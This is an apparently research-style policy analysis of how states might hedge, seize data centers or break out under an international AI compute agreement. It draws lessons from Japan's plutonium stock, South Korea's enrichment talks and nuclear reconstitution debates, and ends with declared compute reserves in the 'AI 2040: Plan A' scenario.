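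A party that buys chips before it has power is harder to interpret. It gains no time under the formula, so it probably has another reason, such as fear of a shortage or of export controls. China rushed to buy memory before the American export controls took effect. Amazon is worried about a shortage. It used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center, according to TechSpot, but now pays earlier to secure them. An observer who judged a state's 2026 purchases by the commercial habits of 2023 would mistake many ordinary purchases for hedges.

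### If the chips are already running

The example describes a party that has to build a new site. Under the MIRI draft, a party with many AI chips would already have working chips in monitored data centers. A host government that expelled the inspectors and took over a large site would have power, a building and installed chips on the first day.

Without any hedge, this party would need eight months: six to find staff and two to train. An empty shell would save no time. A standby team would cut the total to two months, making it the most valuable hedge in this case, although it saved no time on its own in the main example. The operators already at the site could probably do part of the work, so the true saving might be smaller.

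The agreement could make a seized site slower to use. If it had slowed the links between chips, a stock of spare network equipment would save significant time. *The Closing Window* mentions a harsher measure for cases where states don't trust the monitoring, physically disconnecting the chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. A party that seized the site would then have to repeat some of the installation work. But disconnection would also deprive the owner of income from running existing models, so governments are unlikely to accept it for most of their chips.

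Seizure would at least be obvious. Intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centers are, as the commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* points out, and the expelled inspectors would report the takeover the same day. Other parties would therefore have nearly all of the two months to respond, whereas a party quietly filling an empty shell might go unnoticed for several months.

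A shell could still help a party that wanted to expand after seizing its existing sites, but the gain might be modest. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a party that doubled its computing power would speed up its research by only about 40 percent. Large differences still matter, since the follower that needs 12 months to catch a paused leader would need only 4.4 if it had as much computing power as the leader. The follower never has to wait for power, buildings or hardware, because its chips run throughout the pause.

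### If the same capability needs less computing power

Better methods and data steadily reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given ability. This matters a great deal if the endpoint is a model with some dangerous ability, but it doesn't help a party pass a fixed limit any sooner.

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of the rate from threefold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later developers match an ability someone else has already reached.

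Suppose a dangerous ability takes two months of training at the 1-gigawatt site, which holds about 940,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would be enough two years later, and when 16 would be enough. The MIRI draft allows at most 16 outside monitored sites.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | H100-equivalents needed after 2 years | Time until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|
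| 2.23-fold | 189,000 | 14 years |
| 3-fold | 104,000 | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 9,400 | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 260 | Under 3 years |

At the tenfold rate, the party would need only about 10 megawatts after two years. It could probably find that much power in an existing building, which would remove the two longest waits in the example. Breakout would take 19 months with no hedge, the same as with a 1-gigawatt powered shell today, and 13 months if the party already had the chips. Finke also notes that construction could become faster if the smallest site an agreement restricts becomes easier to build. Reserved power and shells would lose most of their value as hedges for reaching a fixed level of ability, while hidden chips and people who knew the latest methods would matter more.

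An agreement would probably slow this process even without its limits on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from developers using more computing power, because the most important new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes, the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If the paper is right, a limit on training would also hold back much of the improvement in efficiency. Epoch AI calculated the 2.23-fold rate in the table from this paper for runs of 10^23 FLOP. The rate is shaky because the experiments behind it stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

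Better data could keep the computing requirement falling even under a limit. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the progress so far. Developers can get such data from an existing model and use its answers to train a new one. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, a smaller language model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with about 3 percent of the computing. A party that had stored a strong model could use distillation to reproduce similar abilities at a much smaller site.

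Large sites would still matter to a party that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals. Even if everyone had access to the same methods, the party with more computing power could train the stronger model, and it would reach that scale sooner if it had reserved the power in advance.

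## What did Japan's nuclear hedge consist of, and what did it bring?

Japan has belonged to the NPT since 1976 and has never built a nuclear weapon, yet it owns far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons. For decades, it has kept this material and the related industry lawful and civilian. If a party to a compute agreement kept chips and data centers ready for a commercial purpose, it would be doing something similar. Japan's experience gives some idea of what a party could gain from such a hedge and what might restrain it.

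### How the option took shape

Japanese leaders kept the question of nuclear weapons open from the 1950s. Samuels and Schoff recount that in 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi told the government's legal bureau to declare that the constitution allowed such weapons for self-defense. Two years later the Foreign Ministry warned against ruling them out. An original member of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission recalled repeated pressure to do basic research on a bomb.

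China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the question more urgent. In January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato obtained President Lyndon Johnson's assurance that the United States would protect Japan with its own nuclear weapons, a policy known as extended deterrence. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) explains that Sato could not announce it because so many Japanese voters were hostile to nuclear weapons. In December 1967 he set out three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. A month later he made them one of four "pillars," alongside disarmament, civilian nuclear power and American protection. Parliament adopted the principles as national policy in 1971, but successive governments have refused to make them law.

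Officials were meanwhile studying whether Japan should build its own weapons. Studies from 1968 and 1970, which became public in the 1990s, found that the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits, and a 1995 study reached the same conclusion. But the Foreign Ministry wrote in a 1969 study that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the NPT, and would make sure that nobody interfered. This is the closest thing to a written hedging policy that has come to light, although it was one ministry's study and not a cabinet decision.

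Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. According to Samuels and Schoff, it ratified the treaty only after much debate and after the United States had given it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel. The government also wanted to be sure that the treaty was compatible with American nuclear protection.

Shinzo Abe repeated Kishi's legal argument in 2002 and Taro Aso did so in 2006, both before they became prime minister. Abe's first government told parliament in 2006 that a minimal nuclear force for self-defense would not necessarily violate the constitution. They were asserting a right to have nuclear weapons, which falls well short of a plan to build them.

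### Plutonium, Rokkasho and rockets

The main part of Japan's alleged hedge is its "closed" nuclear fuel cycle. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate so that other plants can turn it into new fuel. A state could also make weapons from the separated plutonium. Albessard dates the civilian program to the mid-1970s, when the oil crises made Japan want to import less fossil fuel.

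At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 metric tons of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Of this, 9.9 tons were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. Japanese utilities had sent used fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. The stock inside Japan grew by 15 percent during the year, although the country separated no plutonium, because 1.3 tons that a French plant had made into fuel were shipped to the Takahama power station. An observer who saw only the domestic figure might have mistaken this fuel delivery for a military build-up.

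Japan's total plutonium stock is falling slowly. The Japan Times (2019) reported 45.7 tons at the end of 2018, so Japan cut the stock by only 1.3 tons in the next seven years, despite a 2018 policy of shrinking it. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects it to reach 43.7 tons by the end of March 2027. Even at that faster rate, using it all would take about 60 years.

Japan has meanwhile spent more than three decades building a large reprocessing plant in the northern village of Rokkasho. The operator had planned to finish it in 1997. The Nation's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* gives fiscal 2026 as the planned completion date and reports that the site holds 2,968 tons of used fuel. At full capacity, Rokkasho could separate several tons of plutonium a year, while the commission expects Takahama to use about 0.7 tons in fiscal 2026. The plutonium stock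 would grow again unless the operator ran the plant well below capacity or more reactors began to use plutonium fuel.

Japan's space program is weaker evidence of a hedge. *Japan's Nuclear Latency* (Albessard 2022), a study for the French defense ministry's research institute IRSEM, names the space program and plutonium extraction as the two policies that observers find ambiguous. Large rockets have much in common with long-range missiles, and national security has become a more important purpose of Japan's space policy. But Japan also launches weather, navigation and research satellites, and most countries with a serious space program would look like hedgers by this measure.

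### A hedge, an energy policy or a bargaining tool?

Samuels and Schoff adopt Levite's description of Japan as "the most salient example of nuclear hedging." In their account, Japan repeatedly asks the United States to confirm its protection and keeps the foundation for a weapons program in case that protection fails. They point out that Japan pursued the full fuel cycle despite opposition at home and abroad. It kept working on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use, after the United States and others had given them up as too expensive and dangerous.

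Energy policy is a more ordinary explanation for the program. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission says that reprocessing makes better use of uranium and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. Domestic politics also makes the program hard to stop. Aomori Prefecture, where the Rokkasho plant is located, accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and in 1998 the operator promised to remove the fuel if the project failed. Canceling the plant could leave power companies with thousands of tons of used fuel and nowhere to put it. For these reasons, even a government with no interest in weapons might well keep paying for the plant.

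Albessard's 2022 study concludes that Japan cultivates its nuclear latency to discourage Chinese and North Korean aggression and to push Washington into stronger security guarantees. His 2026 paper is more cautious. He still thinks leaders' statements may be signals to adversaries and the United States, but finds it impossible to prove that a coordinated strategy exists at the highest levels.

All three explanations fit the existence of a large plutonium stock, so better evidence has to come from how officials made particular decisions.

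| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate hedge | Cabinet papers protecting the program as a weapons option, or spending with no civilian use | The 1969 ministry study, but no known cabinet decision |
| Energy policy and bureaucratic momentum | Decisions that follow waste storage, fuel costs and local politics even as threats grow | Strong for Rokkasho |
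| Diplomatic lever | Hints about weapons when American protection looks doubtful, followed by new assurances | Suggestive in the 1960s, but other causes are possible |

Two facts suggest that Japan did not manage its hedge tightly. It keeps 78 percent of its plutonium in countries that could refuse to return it in a crisis. In December 2016, the government also decided to scrap Monju, its prototype fast breeder reactor, although North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons that year. A state that valued the program mainly as a hedge would have had good reason to keep the reactor. Monju's long record of accidents and shutdowns explains the decision better.

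Most likely, energy and waste policy built the program and keep it going, while some officials have valued the option it gives Japan to build weapons and some politicians have used that option in diplomacy. The 1969 study suggests that hedging was a motive for at least one ministry, but it can't show that the motive still drives decisions more than 50 years later. The case for a deliberate hedge would be much stronger if Japan found a cheap, politically acceptable way to store used fuel and still went on separating plutonium that its reactors could not use.

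### What kept the option within bounds

International inspectors monitor all of Japan's nuclear material. In 1998 Japan signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access than ordinary inspections. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during 2025. Inspections make it hard for Japan to build a weapon secretly, though they don't remove the option. Albessard thinks it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would fail to notice a weapons program. Japan would then be most vulnerable before it had a working weapon.

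The United States has leverage over Japan through nuclear fuel as well as through the alliance. American law requires partner countries to get US consent before they reprocess fuel supplied by the United States or used in American-designed equipment covered by an agreement. It also lets Washington demand the return of materials and equipment that a partner puts to military use, although Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, warns that such a demand would be hard to enforce and could come too late. A 1988 agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for 30 years. Since 2018, either government can end the agreement on six months' notice, so a Japanese move toward weapons would put the civilian program at risk too.

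Public opinion has been a separate restraint. By early 1955, about 32 million of Japan's 88 million people had signed a petition against nuclear weapons. In a 2023 survey that Albessard cites, 67 percent of respondents supported efforts toward nuclear disarmament, but 85 percent wanted to keep American nuclear protection. Most Japanese voters seem to want that protection without a bomb of their own. If they came to doubt the protection, this restraint might weaken.

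### What Japan gained and what it paid

Japan's clearest gain was American consent to reprocessing, which it secured before it ratified the NPT. The United States also repeatedly promised to protect Japan. Some historians suspect that Sato spoke in favor of Japanese nuclear weapons in the 1960s mainly to obtain such promises, while others are less sure. Since 2010 the two governments have held a regular dialogue on extended deterrence, which they raised to ministerial level in 2024.

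It is harder to show that latency produced these assurances. The United States also gave South Korea a Nuclear Consultative Group, although it had long refused to let South Korea enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Both governments recommitted themselves to the group in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). Washington may reassure allies because they face nuclear-armed neighbors or because their politicians talk about nuclear weapons, whether or not they own plutonium. Latency also gave Japan the option of building its own weapon if it lost American protection, but that option would have helped only if Japan could get through the dangerous period of building one.

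The cost of the hedge depends on why Japan built the program. If Japan would have reprocessed fuel anyway, the weapons option cost almost nothing extra, as with a weather center whose engineers could also train AI models. If weapons were the main reason, the cost includes the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and decades of work on breeder reactors.

Suspicion of Japan is easier to document. The EurAsian Times (2026) describes a Chinese military report on Japan's "remilitarization" and cites the Kyodo news agency's estimate that Japan's entire plutonium stock is enough for several thousand warheads. Most of that stock is in Europe. Chinese officials have political reasons to emphasize the danger, and China did not report its own civilian plutonium for 2024 under the international guidelines that Japan follows. In South Korea, the Peace Foundation's *핵에 여지두는 日 다카이치* (2026) criticized Prime Minister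 Sanae Takaichi for leaving room for nuclear weapons.

Japan could address some of this suspicion by being more open, but its data have become less detailed. Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that the government used to list holdings by facility and process but now combines the figures for the two main operators. The totals remain precise, but outsiders can no longer follow the material through each plant.

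### The non-nuclear principles in 2026

Takaichi's government plans to finish revising Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026. In October she told parliament that Japan still upheld the non-nuclear principles but that their wording was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) that the government was considering an exception to the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. The government could build on a 2010 statement by Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada that a government might have to allow an American ship carrying nuclear weapons to call at a Japanese port in an emergency. It may also remove a reference to the principles from its arms export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference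 to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the *Asahi Shimbun*.

An emergency exception would let American nuclear weapons into Japan, but it would not bring Japan any closer to building its own, and it might even make Japan more dependent on the United States. Albessard reads the debate as an effort to strengthen the alliance. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for China's state news agency, instead calls the change the easiest first step toward Japan's "nuclear ambitions." An adviser to Takaichi gave that reading some support in December 2025 by telling reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. But Takaichi has rejected even nuclear sharing, in which Japan would host American weapons permanently and take part in decisions about their use.

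The Japanese public is more evenly divided over the ban on entry than over a Japanese bomb. In a Nikkei poll from late 2025, 46 percent wanted to keep the three principles as they were and 39 percent wanted to revise the ban. Japan has relied partly on political promises to reassure its neighbors, so rewording those promises can cause alarm even if its plutonium stock stays the same.

### South Korea's latency debate

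South Korea has nearly the opposite problem. It has a large nuclear industry and powerful missiles, but it cannot produce the material for a weapon. Its politicians also discuss nuclear weapons much more openly. Albessard attributes this to the immediate threat from North Korea and to the lack of a legacy like that of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Former president Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that the country might need its own weapons, but his successor, Lee Jae Myung, does not call for them.

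Under a 1972 agreement with the United States, South Korea gave up reprocessing and enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material. A new agreement in 2015 created a joint commission to consider them and capped any future enrichment at 20 percent, well below weapons grade. In November 2025 the two governments announced that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

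Seoul says its request is about fuel supply and waste. National security adviser Wi Sung-lac called the purpose purely economic, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). South Korea has a large reactor industry and a growing stock of used fuel, so the explanation is credible. North Korea nevertheless accused Washington of helping the South become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state." Whatever Lee's government intends, the new plants would serve a weapons program as well as they would serve the reactor industry.

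Progress has been slow. South Korea and the United States opened formal talks on June 2, 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). By late July they had not scheduled the second round, and South Korea's foreign minister was asking his American counterpart for faster progress (Prokerala, *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio*, 2026). In September they were still discussing changes to the 2015 agreement (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026).

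Open talk of weapons may be part of the difficulty. *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026) reports a warning from Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, that such talk could complicate South Korea's negotiations. Japan got its consent while officially renouncing nuclear weapons, whereas South Korea is asking for similar rights during a public debate about building them, which gives its supplier more reason to hesitate. But suppliers don't treat every country alike. An editorial in the same newspaper, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), criticizes Washington for being willing to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia while South Korea waited.

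### What carries over to compute

Japan's experience with its supplier probably applies to a compute agreement, because most member states would depend on foreign chips as Japan depended on American fuel and consent. A supplier could allow large civilian sites on condition that inspectors had access, and threaten to stop deliveries if the owner repurposed the sites. It would have less influence over a state that already had all the chips it needed, just as Washington would struggle to recover plutonium that Japan had already separated.

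Motives would probably be mixed for AI compute too. A government might subsidize an underused data center because a region wanted jobs, a utility had signed a long contract or a ministry did not want to admit a mistake. Other parties could easily mistake such a site for a hedge. They would learn more about the government's motives by asking who would lose money or office if the site closed than by measuring its capacity.

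Inspectors can count both plutonium and chips, but counting provides less reassurance about chips. At Japan's reprocessing plants, the measured plutonium stock in 2025 was within about 3 kilograms of the recorded 3.8 tons. Chip counts could be even more accurate, because chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers. However, finding all the plutonium in storage shows that nobody is making a weapon with it, while inspectors who find all the chips in their racks still have to check what the chips are computing.

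Plutonium also ages far more slowly than chips. Natural decay removed only about 0.03 percent of the stock at Japan's reprocessing and fuel plants in 2025, so Japan could leave its plutonium alone for decades and keep most of its option to build weapons. A stored stock of chips would lose most of its share of the world's computing power within three years if chip production continued. A party that wanted to keep up with its rivals would have to replace its chips every few years, and inspectors would have a chance to see each new purchase.

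Civilian use depletes a stock of plutonium but not a stock of chips. Japan can reassure its neighbors by burning its plutonium as reactor fuel, because that leaves less for weapons. Chips that serve customers in a data center remain available for training, and they earn money while stored chips do not. The cheapest way to hedge with chips is therefore to run them every day, and a large idle stock would be harder to explain than Japan's plutonium is.

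Storage abroad also works differently for chips than for plutonium. Japan cannot use the plutonium in Britain and France until someone ships it home, which takes months and attracts attention. A state could use chips in another country over the internet on the day it decided to break out. Storing them abroad would restrain it only if the host controlled access to the machines and was willing to cut the state off.

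## Can the ability to rebuild deter a cheater?

If Japan has been hedging, it has done so to protect itself. Some nuclear strategists think latent capability could also protect an agreement. They argue that if every party could quickly rebuild what it had given up, a cheater would soon face equals again and would gain too little to make cheating worthwhile.

Christopher Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea that the ability to rebuild can deter a cheater back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority could not have stopped a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. The planners therefore wanted to spread similar plants among the major powers, so that if one government seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and be at no disadvantage.

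### Two schemes for deterrence without weapons

The best-known version of this idea comes from the journalist Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without creating a world government to enforce the ban. States would dismantle every weapon, but the former nuclear powers would stay ready, by agreement, to build new ones. Perkovich and Acton explain in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* that this would mean keeping fissile material, production plants and trained workers. Schell would also have allowed missile defenses, because a large, tested defense could probably stop the few untested weapons a cheater could build in secret.

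If a state broke the ban, the states it threatened would rearm too, and the old balance of terror would return. A government that foresaw this would have little reason to cheat. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint." A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that this left the world living under nuclear deterrence. The reviewer was right, but Schell intended this and thought the threat would be much less terrifying if it took weeks to carry out. Twenty-five years later, in *The Power of Abolition*, Schell added that if a great power such as Russia broke the ban, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms.

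Mazarr proposed a less drastic scheme in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and again in a book he edited in 1997. States would take their weapons apart, for example by removing warheads from missiles, and store the parts separately.

| | Schell | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|
| What states dismantle | All nuclear weapons | Weapons, but not all their main parts |
| What they keep | Fissile material, plants and trained workers | Missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads |
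| What inspectors watch | Production plants | Stored parts |
| Time to rebuild | Perhaps weeks | Days or weeks for a few dozen weapons |
| Response to a violation | Threatened states build new weapons | Threatened states reassemble old ones |

Neither scheme works unless the parties know when they may rearm. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon called for clear rules on when the major powers may do so. A compute agreement would need such rules because a party that answered a violation by moving chips into its empty halls could look like a second violator.

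### The race to rebuild

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, doubted that a disarmed world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) points out that the world had no nuclear weapons when war began in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before it ended. In a disarmed world, every government would have to assume that its enemies would start rebuilding as soon as war looked likely, so it would start too. The first to finish could bomb its enemies' nuclear plants, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. It could also attack their leaders and demand surrender. Schelling therefore expected a dozen or so countries to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of one another's plants to strike.

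In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, a chapter in Mazarr's book, Waltz (1997) argued, as Ford quotes him, "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence." Waltz imagined an aggressor seizing a city such as Hamburg before its opponents had rearmed. After rearming, they could recover the city only by threatening a nuclear war that would do far more harm than losing the city. He also argued that well-protected arsenals had removed the temptation to strike first, and that it would return without them.

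The problem is worse when countries have few weapons. Schelling lists Charles Glaser's 2008 essay *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* among the few recent works that openly question total disarmament. The strategist Herman Kahn made a related argument in 1960. Ten hidden weapons could be decisive against a country with none, though they hardly matter to one with a thousand.

In *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a New Paradigms Forum essay, Ford points out that a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has reason to begin earlier in a crisis. The slower side may therefore be the one that starts the race. Perkovich and Acton write that a race could also start if a government begins rebuilding only to show resolve and its opponent believes it is actually rearming. They report that such dangers led the defense expert Michael Quinlan to prefer a few small arsenals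 to purely virtual ones.

Mazarr replied that governments were "highly unlikely" to plan to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Ford answers that the winner of a race would be tempted to strike regardless of its plans, unless its rival's plants were safe from attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that the first weapons back on alert would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford answers that if ready weapons are stabilizing, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them. Ford's argument is stronger in both cases. Schelling suggested an emergency agreement to rearm, under which all sides would build small deterrent forces while the existing inspections continued. He said it "might, just might" work, and it would require enemies to negotiate quickly at the start of a war.

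Some states would not be deterred even by rivals that were certain to rearm. Ford gives the example of a weak country that wants nuclear weapons to offset a neighbor's much stronger army. It might accept a return to nuclear arsenals if that ended its weakness. A cheater might also doubt that anyone would respond. Ford cites the former weapons inspector David Kay, who observed that governments have often overlooked violations because admitting them would force hard choices. After the First World War, for example, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was rearming.

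### Protecting the means to rebuild

In 2010, physicist Sidney Drell and geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz proposed protecting rebuilding capacity in deep tunnels, where it would be "hardened, buried, and distributed." A state without such capacity could ally with one that had it. If the capacity could survive a first strike, the winner of a race to rebuild would have much less reason to strike first, so the proposal addresses the central point of Schelling's objection.

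Ford doubts that it would work, because the tunnels would protect the parts but not their assembly. An enemy has to find and sink an armed submarine on patrol to remove it. If the submarine is in port and its warheads are in storage elsewhere, a strike on the storage site, the assembly plant, the port or the roads between them is enough to keep it from being armed, so the defender has to protect them all.

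Inspection makes the parts needed to rebuild easier to find. Schell suggested that states could scatter their production plants once rearmament began, but Perkovich and Acton reply that inspectors would already have revealed the plants' locations, so an enemy could destroy them before anyone moved them. Mazarr conceded that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure that anyone could resolve the conflict.

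A shorter essay, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (Ford, 2010), reports a more hopeful view that rivals would have to trust each other much more before they agreed to disarm, and that this trust would make a race less likely. Others answer that the scheme was supposed to work without such trust. Ford's own view is that potential weapons can at least replace some real ones. American governments have acted on this belief since the 1990s. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the government expected modernized factories to let it keep fewer warheads in reserve. But the United States still had thousands of weapons throughout this period, and no group of rivals has ever relied on rebuilding alone.

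### Could rebuilding capacity survive under a compute agreement?

The nuclear debate suggests that the ability to rebuild can deter a cheater only under three conditions. The other parties' capacity must survive an attack, they must be able to restart about as fast as the cheater, and the cheater must gain little by finishing first.

Large data centers are unlikely to survive an attack. They are visible to satellites, and fewer than a hundred sites hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power. The MIRI draft would make them even easier to target by requiring parties to gather their chips at declared sites. A state could bury a data hall, but a 1-gigawatt site gives off about a gigawatt of heat, so it needs large cooling equipment at the surface. An attacker could also destroy the transformers, which take years to replace.

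Stored chips are easier to protect. The chips for a 1-gigawatt site would take up about 5,200 Blackwell racks, which a state could divide among dozens of warehouses. Trained models are even easier to protect, because a state can keep copies in many places. But Ford's objection to the tunnels also applies to the chips. They are useless until someone moves them to a site with power, and under the MIRI draft inspectors would know where the chips were.

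Unlike Schell's disarmed states, the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons under a compute agreement, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing the other's data centers. Their arsenals would do less to prevent sabotage or cyberattacks, which are harder to trace and cause less damage. Even so, the survival of these two countries' ability to rebuild looks more achievable than it did in the nuclear debate. A middle-sized party without nuclear weapons would have to depend on an ally.

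### Would the parties restart at the same speed?

Mazarr thought unequal rebuilding speeds were perhaps the most serious problem for virtual arsenals. Ford mentions that Russia can probably make far more plutonium warhead components than the United States, because it continually remanufactures its warheads. Mazarr also feared that dictatorships would rebuild faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups could cause delays. Ford finds it hard to imagine how a treaty could equalize rebuilding speeds, since they depend on secret designs, military procedures and new technology.

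The United States also has about seven times as much computing power as China. Whether this matters depends on the endpoint. If the endpoint is the training limit in the MIRI draft, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could pass it in about nine hours. A far larger American site would pass it only a few hours sooner.

The gap would matter much more in a race to build the strongest model. Under Gan's square-root rule, China's research would move at a little under 40 percent of US speed. Ford's reasoning about slow rebuilders suggests that China would then have more reason than the United States to restart early in a crisis.

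The planners of 1946 would have kept rival countries balanced by placing nuclear plants in them. American export controls on AI chips do the opposite. Negotiators could instead agree on how much computing power each side may hold in reserve, or have the larger holder destroy some of its chips, but either option would require the leading country to give up much of its lead.

A party may also rebuild more slowly than it expects. The United States closed its factory for plutonium warhead components in 1989, and by Ford's account the first component from a replacement plant did not pass quality review until 2007. Engineers setting out to refurbish a different warhead found that nobody knew how to make one of its materials anymore. The government had kept few records, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. An AI training team that had been on standby for ten years could have similar trouble.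 Nuclear planners could hold drills, though Ford warns that a rival might mistake a drill for real rearmament. But a full-scale practice run for AI training would itself violate a training limit.

Even if all the parties could restart equally fast, the cheater would start first. Its lead would be the time the others took to notice the violation and decide what to do.

### How much would the first to finish gain?

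For nuclear weapons, the record is mildly reassuring. Perkovich and Acton argue that nuclear weapons have helped states defend themselves but not take and hold territory. They expect a lone violator to be isolated and eventually defeated. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But it did use the weapon twice in 1945, during a war, which is the case that worried Schelling.

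Whether a lead in AI would be more decisive depends largely on whether it would grow. People who expect it to grow argue that a stronger model would speed up work on its successor, so the leader would pull further ahead every month. The best evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The argument also assumes that faster research will not soon run short of chips or good ideas, and that the leader can turn better models into power over its rivals. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that might require disabling its arsenal or making it useless, and METR's study provides no evidence on whether AI could do this.

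People who expect a lead to be brief argue that better training methods and distillation let others catch up using few resources. They think a lead of a few months would disappear before the leader could do much with it, because factories, armies and governments change slowly.

The evidence that rivals can catch up easily comes from a market where companies publish research and sell access to their models. A cheater would probably hide its model, so rivals couldn't distill it or study its methods. They would still know that the result was possible, and spies might tell them more. The evidence for a growing lead comes from a company that never stopped training and has plenty of chips, but a state that had just broken out with one large site might progress much more slowly. A cheater's lead seems likely to last longer than today's commercial leads, but nobody has shown that it would keep growing.

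The credibility of the other parties' threat to restart also depends on what they fear. A second nuclear arsenal can deter use of the first, because each side can punish the other for using its weapons. A second very powerful AI model would help a country that was mainly afraid of falling behind. But the MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building a system that humans cannot control. A party that fears such a system would see a second one as an additional danger to itself, so a cheater might reasonably doubt that the party would build one.

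## Could an agreement include declared compute reserves?

Negotiators could decide in advance how much computing power each party may hold idle in case the agreement fails. The most detailed proposal for such a declared reserve is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from AI Futures Project, a small group of AI forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan came out in July and calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group recommends the plan but puts the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

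Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let computing power keep growing. Governments would restrict the riskier new algorithms, and companies would improve their models mainly by using more chips. Plan A favors chips because inspectors can watch them and soldiers can destroy them, whereas nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Spare computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. If the deal failed, however, the parties would race with far more chips than they had when they signed it.

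### Cold storage and compute destruction

Plan A would keep a reserve at roughly the pre-deal balance and make all newer compute easy to destroy. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, the reserve, called "cold storage," would be 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese, with 12 percent for everyone else. The computing power in daily use in 2040 would be 35 percent American and 20 percent Chinese, with 45 percent for everyone else.

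The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. A reserve of that size would give the United States 160 million, China 16 million and other countries 24 million. China's share could fill 17 one-gigawatt sites with Blackwell chips. The authors have also suggested a smaller reserve, divided in similar proportions, which would be less dangerous if the agreement failed.

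They call the arrangement for the newer chips "mutually assured compute destruction." It would work as follows:

1. Each side declares its chips and puts its agreed reserve into cold storage.
2. Each side builds its new data centers in a third country where its rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.
3. The new chips run only while they keep receiving codes from the rival government.
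4. Companies publish what their research data centers are doing, so other governments can spot dangerous work and demand that it stop.
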